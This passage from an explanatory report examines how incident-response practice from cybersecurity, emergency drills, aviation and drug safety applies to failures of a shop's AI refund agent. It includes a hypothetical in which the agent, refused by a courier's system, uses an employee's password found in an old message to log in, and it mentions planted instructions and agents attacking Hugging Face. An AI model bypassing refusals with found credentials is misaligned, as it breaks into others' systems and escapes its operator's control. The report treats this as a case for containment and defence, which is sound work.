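The accounts of the CISA, In-Q-Tel and RAND exercises rest on what organisers observed and what participants thought. None compares how participants and non-participants handled a later incident. The evidence on emergency planning exercises has the same weakness, although emergency planners have been running them for many more years. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research on exercises for health emergencies. Participants commonly said that they knew the plans better and felt more confident afterwards, but few studies looked at performance in a real emergency. Confidence is a doubtful substitute for evidence of performance, because an easy exercise can raise it without making anyone better prepared.

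Evidence from maternity wards is stronger because emergencies during birth are common enough to count. Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues (2006), in *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?*, compared births at a Bristol hospital before and after it introduced regular training with simulated emergencies. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from about 87 to 45 per 10,000. But the study covered only one hospital and had no control group, so other improvements in care over the same years could explain part of the fall.

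Randomised trials were less encouraging. Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to a day of team training or none (*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, 2017). Overall complication rates were about the same in both groups. Injuries to babies whose shoulders had become stuck were about half as common in the trained group, but the study measured several outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) studied 12 Scottish units that began training at different times in a random order, and found no clear improvement in babies' condition five minutes after birth.

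These trials tested hands-on practice, which is closer to a live drill than to a discussion. Talking through an emergency is unlikely to work better. But maternity staff already deal with emergencies regularly, while the shop's staff may never have switched off the agent, so the shop's staff could gain more from a first attempt.

Evidence from cybersecurity is mostly weaker. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* found that breaches cost an average of $2.66 million less at organisations that had an incident response team and tested their plan than at organisations that did neither. But organisations that test their plans probably also have better security and more staff. The figure also combines the effects of having a team and testing the plan, so it doesn't measure the value of exercises alone.

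An exercise can find a real problem that nobody then fixes. The public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, found that earlier exercises had shown the local police that their duty officer would have too much to do in a major attack. The force had not fixed this, and on the night he was overwhelmed. This is a strong argument for giving every repair an owner and a deadline, and for checking later that it was done.

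The shop can test its own exercises with little effort. Suppose it has eight support shifts. It picks four at random to do the tabletop, and a month later gives all eight the same unannounced drill, with a new fault on a test copy of the agent. If all four trained shifts stop the refunds faster than all four untrained ones, that is fairly good evidence that the tabletop helped, because chance alone would produce this result only once in 70 tries. A mixed result would be harder to interpret with so few shifts, and the shop would need to repeat the test before dropping the exercise.

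## Where cybersecurity practice fits AI failures and where it does not

Much of the shop's failure plan, including its severity levels, evidence rules and containment steps, comes from computer security. Security teams mostly prepare for attackers who exploit a weakness in a system and harm the organisation that runs it. The courier fault involved no attacker, and every login was genuine. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes security as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system.

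### Practices that carry over

The cybersecurity practice of containing an incident before diagnosing it transfers well to AI failures, because containment works whatever the cause. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a fictional electricity company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action because someone has tampered with a source it reads. Operators could stop acting on the assistant's advice as soon as they doubted it. This would protect the grid even if the source were just out of date.

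Named roles are just as useful. In the grid example, part of the delay comes from confusion over whether the vendor or the operator is responsible. But a security team will also need engineers who know the model's history. Robert Saul, who runs customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, points out in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that these engineers may never have taken part in an incident response. He recommends including them in tabletop exercises, another security practice that carries over to AI failures.

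Severity levels work for AI failures if the team also accounts for how often a fault occurs. A security score typically reflects how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how much damage would follow. When a fault occurs at random, its rate matters more. If a shop handles 100,000 conversations a day, a wrong refund of $40 in one conversation out of 50 costs it about $80,000 a day, while the same refund in one out of 10,000 costs $400.

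Preserving evidence may matter even more for AI failures than in cybersecurity, because AI faults can be hard to reproduce. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours securing logs, versions and the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and keeping the record of what the system did separate from any explanation of it. This is one blogger's early-stage proposal, but the advice is sound, because an engineer who starts by writing "the model got confused" may never think to save the courier's file.

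In a blameless review, reviewers look for what made a mistake likely instead of who made it. This is harder after an AI system issues a wrong refund than after a break-in, because there is no intruder to blame, only colleagues. An engineer who expects punishment for editing a prompt may leave the edit off the list of recent changes that investigators start from.

### Failures without an attacker

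The 169 publicly reported incidents that Brennen describes come from a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI. Only about eight involved an attacker. The other 95% were unintentional, with causes that included drift, discrimination, user error and unauthorised decisions.

Attacks may make up a larger share of incidents today. Pustozerova and colleagues class a significant fraction of recent incidents involving language models and agents as security-related. They also cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap methods such as phishing and stolen passwords to sophisticated attacks on models. Unless the balance has changed enormously, a plan that covers only attacks will miss many of the failures a company faces.

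Security monitoring looks for signs of an intruder, such as unfamiliar logins, known malicious files or unusual network traffic. The courier fault produced none of these. Looking for an attacker can also waste time, as it did at Cloudflare in November 2025.

Cybersecurity has a much clearer definition of an incident than AI does, based on loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, quotes OWASP's complaint from July 2025 that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. The firm distinguishes AI that someone attacks, AI that someone misuses and AI that breaks.

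NIST is working on the problem. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance for each. Malfunction includes invented facts, flattery that encourages delusions, and operational failures. But the work on misuse and malfunction will focus on national security and public safety, so the shop will probably have to write its own rules for wrong refunds.

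Some harm involves no malfunction either. Suppose the shop's agent asks for a photo before refunding a broken item. Blind customers find this harder and give up more often, so they get fewer refunds. The agent is following the policy exactly, and the problem won't show up in error logs or security tools. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "integration harm" separately from AI failures and cyberattacks, and concludes that no single approach can prevent every kind of harm it covers. The shop could find the photo problem by comparing outcomes between groups of customers, or by asking blind customers to try the agent before release.

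### When a fault began, and whether it will happen again

Investigators can often date a break-in to the first unauthorised login, though finding it may take months. In the shop's tabletop scenario, refunds rose by 2% a day for ten days, and no single day was the obvious start. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats as unsettled both when an AI incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

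This matters when the shop has to compensate customers or meet a reporting deadline. It can record when the earliest affected conversation it can find took place, when a measure passed a stated limit, and when someone noticed the problem. It also needs old records. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months for the systems it covers, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that these may expire before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. Logs may also expire before anyone notices a slow fault that no attacker caused.

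A security analyst can usually reproduce a working exploit on the same version of a program, but a language model may behave differently each time it runs. If a fault appears in one run out of 50 with an identical conversation, the analyst needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, so a few normal answers don't justify closing the case.

Agents make this harder because their behaviour also depends on stored memory, replies from tools and messages from other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that these parts combine while the agent runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. They recommend recording what the agent read from and wrote to memory, which tools and permissions it had, and which tasks it passed to other agents. With these records, the shop could show what happened even if it never reproduces the incident.

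### Why a fix is harder to check than a patch

After patching a security flaw, an engineer can run the original exploit to confirm that it no longer works, although the patch can break other things. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain that fixing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its design or narrowing its purpose. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they have, and once the supplier changes it, they can't reproduce the original problem to check the repair.

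Testing a retrained model takes many runs, as a canary release does. To show that a fault now appears in fewer than one run in 500, the team needs about 1,500 runs without the fault, and the result applies only to conversations like those tested.

Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault. In the shop's shadow test, the better of two classifiers misclassified 170 conversations that the other had got right. A retrained model therefore needs replay and a canary, like any other new candidate.

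Where possible, the shop should use ordinary software to fix the fault. When it changed the refund function to reject blank amounts, a few tests were enough to confirm that the function always did so. The shop can't make a similarly testable fix to an agent that is too easily persuaded, although a lower refund ceiling limits the cost.

### Reporting flaws from outside

In computer security, an outside researcher who finds a weakness usually tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The weakness gets an identifier in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so other companies can check whether they use the affected product. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that extending this practice to AI would make organisations more aware of weaknesses they now overlook.

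*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one known entry on the CVE list, as of September 2022, that concerned a machine-learning model. The entry described how someone could copy a company's spam filter and use the copy to get past the original. CVE identifiers have since become more common for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite four from 2025 and 2026, including one for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

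Identifiers suit these cases because engineers can say which product has the weakness and whether a fix has removed it. They work much less well for tendencies, such as an agent giving in to insistent customers. If an update lowers the rate from 3% of conversations to 2%, it is hard to say whether the flaw is still there.

Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to illustrate the difficulty. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is almost useless, and even thousands may call only for routine retraining. An easy method for getting any message past the filter, however, is worth reporting. For other systems, a single error may be unacceptable. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, and propose that developers publish that intent and scope in detail. An independent panel would settle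 disputes, and the scope could expand to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen.

The panel would have difficulty judging complaints. For example, a customer might publish 12 conversations in which the shop's agent refused refunds to people with foreign names. These could reflect a real pattern, or the customer could have picked them from hundreds of ordinary refusals. Only the shop has the overall refusal rates, and it has an interest in dismissing the complaint. Cattell and colleagues recognise both dangers, but the panel was untested when they proposed it.

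*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but to identify the AI system, most asked only for the model's name. Developers also need the version and the product it was running in. A researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies had to complete several forms.

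Their answer is a single form with six required fields. It accepts every kind of flaw, an approach taken from a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. Early questions cover whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could misuse the flaw, and the answers determine which questions appear next. The reporter can send the result to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. If a report concerns child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to hold as evidence, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead.

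*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a similar system, in which organisations subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of impact. It also calls for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could help attackers, though FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default. They also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements, and that large companies will find it easier to connect to the system. Because FLARE-AI accepts everything, recipients have more sorting to do, and one weak report could now reach a dozen companies. Researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

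### When an agent acts without permission

Suppose the shop's agent is trying to locate a parcel, and the courier's system refuses its request. The agent finds an employee's password in an old message, logs in and gets the location. This is a break-in for the courier, and for the shop it is also a failure of the agent's behaviour, because nobody told the agent to bypass the refusal.

Current security categories fit this case badly. Raunak and Cihon use a definition of an attack on AI that covers threats to the AI system, to systems it enables or creates, and to information stored on them. The courier's system is none of these. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes AI in a security incident as a target, a deceiver or a "force-multiplier". The deceiver and the force-multiplier each serve an attacker or a defender, but the shop's agent served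 neither. The presentation dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Security tools are still the right way to contain such an event. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, argues in the NIST workshop programme that containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do instead of which part of a network it can reach. Blocking all traffic to the courier would also stop legitimate lookups, but the shop can revoke the agent's accounts, change every password the agent might have read, and keep the logs where the agent can't alter them.

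Investigators have to determine whether an outsider hid instructions in something the agent read, which is a familiar kind of attack, or the agent took this route on its own. A security analyst can search the inputs for planted instructions while an engineer tests whether the agent does the same thing without them.

Recovery is the stage that differs most from the response to an ordinary break-in. After a break-in, the team removes the intruder and closes the way in, but here the intruder is the shop's own product. A fresh copy with the same instructions and tools might use the next password it finds, so the shop should test it on a varied set of refused requests before giving it access again. The shop should also immediately tell the courier, which has its own investigation to run.

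Experts in AI security already expect more of this. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission rules for agents third in importance, and threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on fifth in cost-effectiveness.

### Who should own AI incidents

The best argument for giving AI incidents to the security team is that it already has people on call, practised procedures and authority to act. Saul says that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline" and that the same planning cycle applies, with new assets, people and kinds of failure. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends that companies build on the staff and structures they already have for other incidents.

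A single team also avoids arguments over who should handle an incident. When refunds surge at night, nobody knows whether the cause is a thief, a bad prompt or the courier's feed. If the fault costs the shop $3,300 an hour and two teams spend 20 minutes deciding whose problem it is, the shop loses another $1,100.

One argument for a separate function is that security teams may not be suited to handling every kind of AI failure. *AI incident response plans*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, presents security as only one of several categories of AI failure and argues that plans must cover the others too. Judging whether an agent treats blind customers unfairly takes knowledge of statistics, discrimination law and the shop's own policy. A security team judged by the number of break-ins may also give such complaints a low priority.

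For the most capable models, Xiyue also argues that outside evaluators should check the developer's account and public officials should decide what risk is acceptable. The developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also a commercial reason to reach a reassuring conclusion. A separate team inside the company would not solve this, because it would answer to the same managers.

Lambros rejects both extremes and would keep the usual response cycle but change how teams detect, contain, recover from and investigate failures. Neither Amazon's view nor Zenity's has much evidence behind it. Both companies sell services in this area, and the workshop programme gives only short summaries of their talks, without data.

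It makes sense for the shop to have one phone number and one incident commander until someone has contained the damage. After that, the payments manager can lead an investigation into wrong refunds, and a security engineer can lead one into a break-in. If the agent has used someone else's password, the two of them need to work together, with the commander still in charge. A company that develops its own models may have enough behavioural failures to justify a permanent team for them, but that team should share a phone number and commander with the security team.

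### What other fields supply

Aviation has protected reporting and investigators who are independent of the airline, and AI is far behind. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that the AI records lacked detail about the systems and relied on second-hand accounts. According to the NIST programme, she recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure, along with a confidential way to submit reports.

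Drug safety is a better model than cybersecurity for harm from ordinary use, since a drug can injure people who take it as directed. After a drug goes on sale, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects without asking doctors to prove the cause. They often don't know how many people took the drug, so they may compare the share of its reports that mention a particular complaint with the share for other drugs.

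The same calculation could help an AI incident database, which rarely knows how many people use each system. Suppose it holds 400 reports about customer-support agents. Of 80 reports about agents built on one model, 12 describe a refund that the agent promised but never made. Of the other 320 reports, 12 describe the same thing. The proportional reporting ratio is

(12 ÷ 80) ÷ (12 ÷ 320) = 4

Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a reason to investigate if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a ratio doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because one well-known news story can prompt many similar reports.

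Teams that handle routine AI errors can borrow the "error budget" from software operations. Teams that run large websites often set a number of failures they will accept in a given period, and stop releasing new features when they reach it. If the shop accepted errors in up to 3% of its 64,800 monthly refunds, its budget would be about 1,940 wrong refunds a month. A fault that added 83 wrong refunds an hour would use up that budget in about a day. Data leaks should not have a budget, because even one calls for a response.

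### Practice by practice

| Practice | What transfers | What to change | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named roles | One incident commander, with deputies | Add model engineers and people who know the policy | Security staff may not recognise a wrong answer |
| Preserved evidence | Secure the logs before explaining the event | Record memory, tool replies, permissions and versions in advance | The fault may never happen again under observation |
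| Severity levels | A scale agreed before the incident | Add how often the fault occurs | Chance errors can be trivial or ruinous depending on their rate |
| Containment | Act before knowing the cause | Remove tools and permissions as well as network access | A faulty agent may be using access it legitimately has |
| Rehearsal | Tabletops and drills | Include scenarios with no attacker | Staff may otherwise wait for signs of a break-in |
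| Blameless review | Look for causes instead of culprits | Protect people who admit to prompt and data changes | Without an intruder, blame falls on colleagues |
| Detection | Continuous monitoring | Check outcomes, and compare them between groups of customers | Wrong answers and unfair policies leave no trace of an intruder |
| Dating the incident | A written timeline | Record the first known case, the limit crossed and the time of discovery | A gradual fault has no moment of breach |
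| Reproduction | Try to repeat the fault | Run the same case many times | One normal answer proves little |
| Identifiers and disclosure | Private reports, time to fix, legal protection | Accept behavioural flaws, and report rates with examples | A tendency has no clear boundary between present and fixed |
| Patching | Test the repair before release | Treat a retrained model as a new candidate | Retraining can change unrelated behaviour |
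| Recovery from an intrusion | Revoke access and tell those affected | Retest the agent before restoring its access | A fresh copy may do the same thing again |
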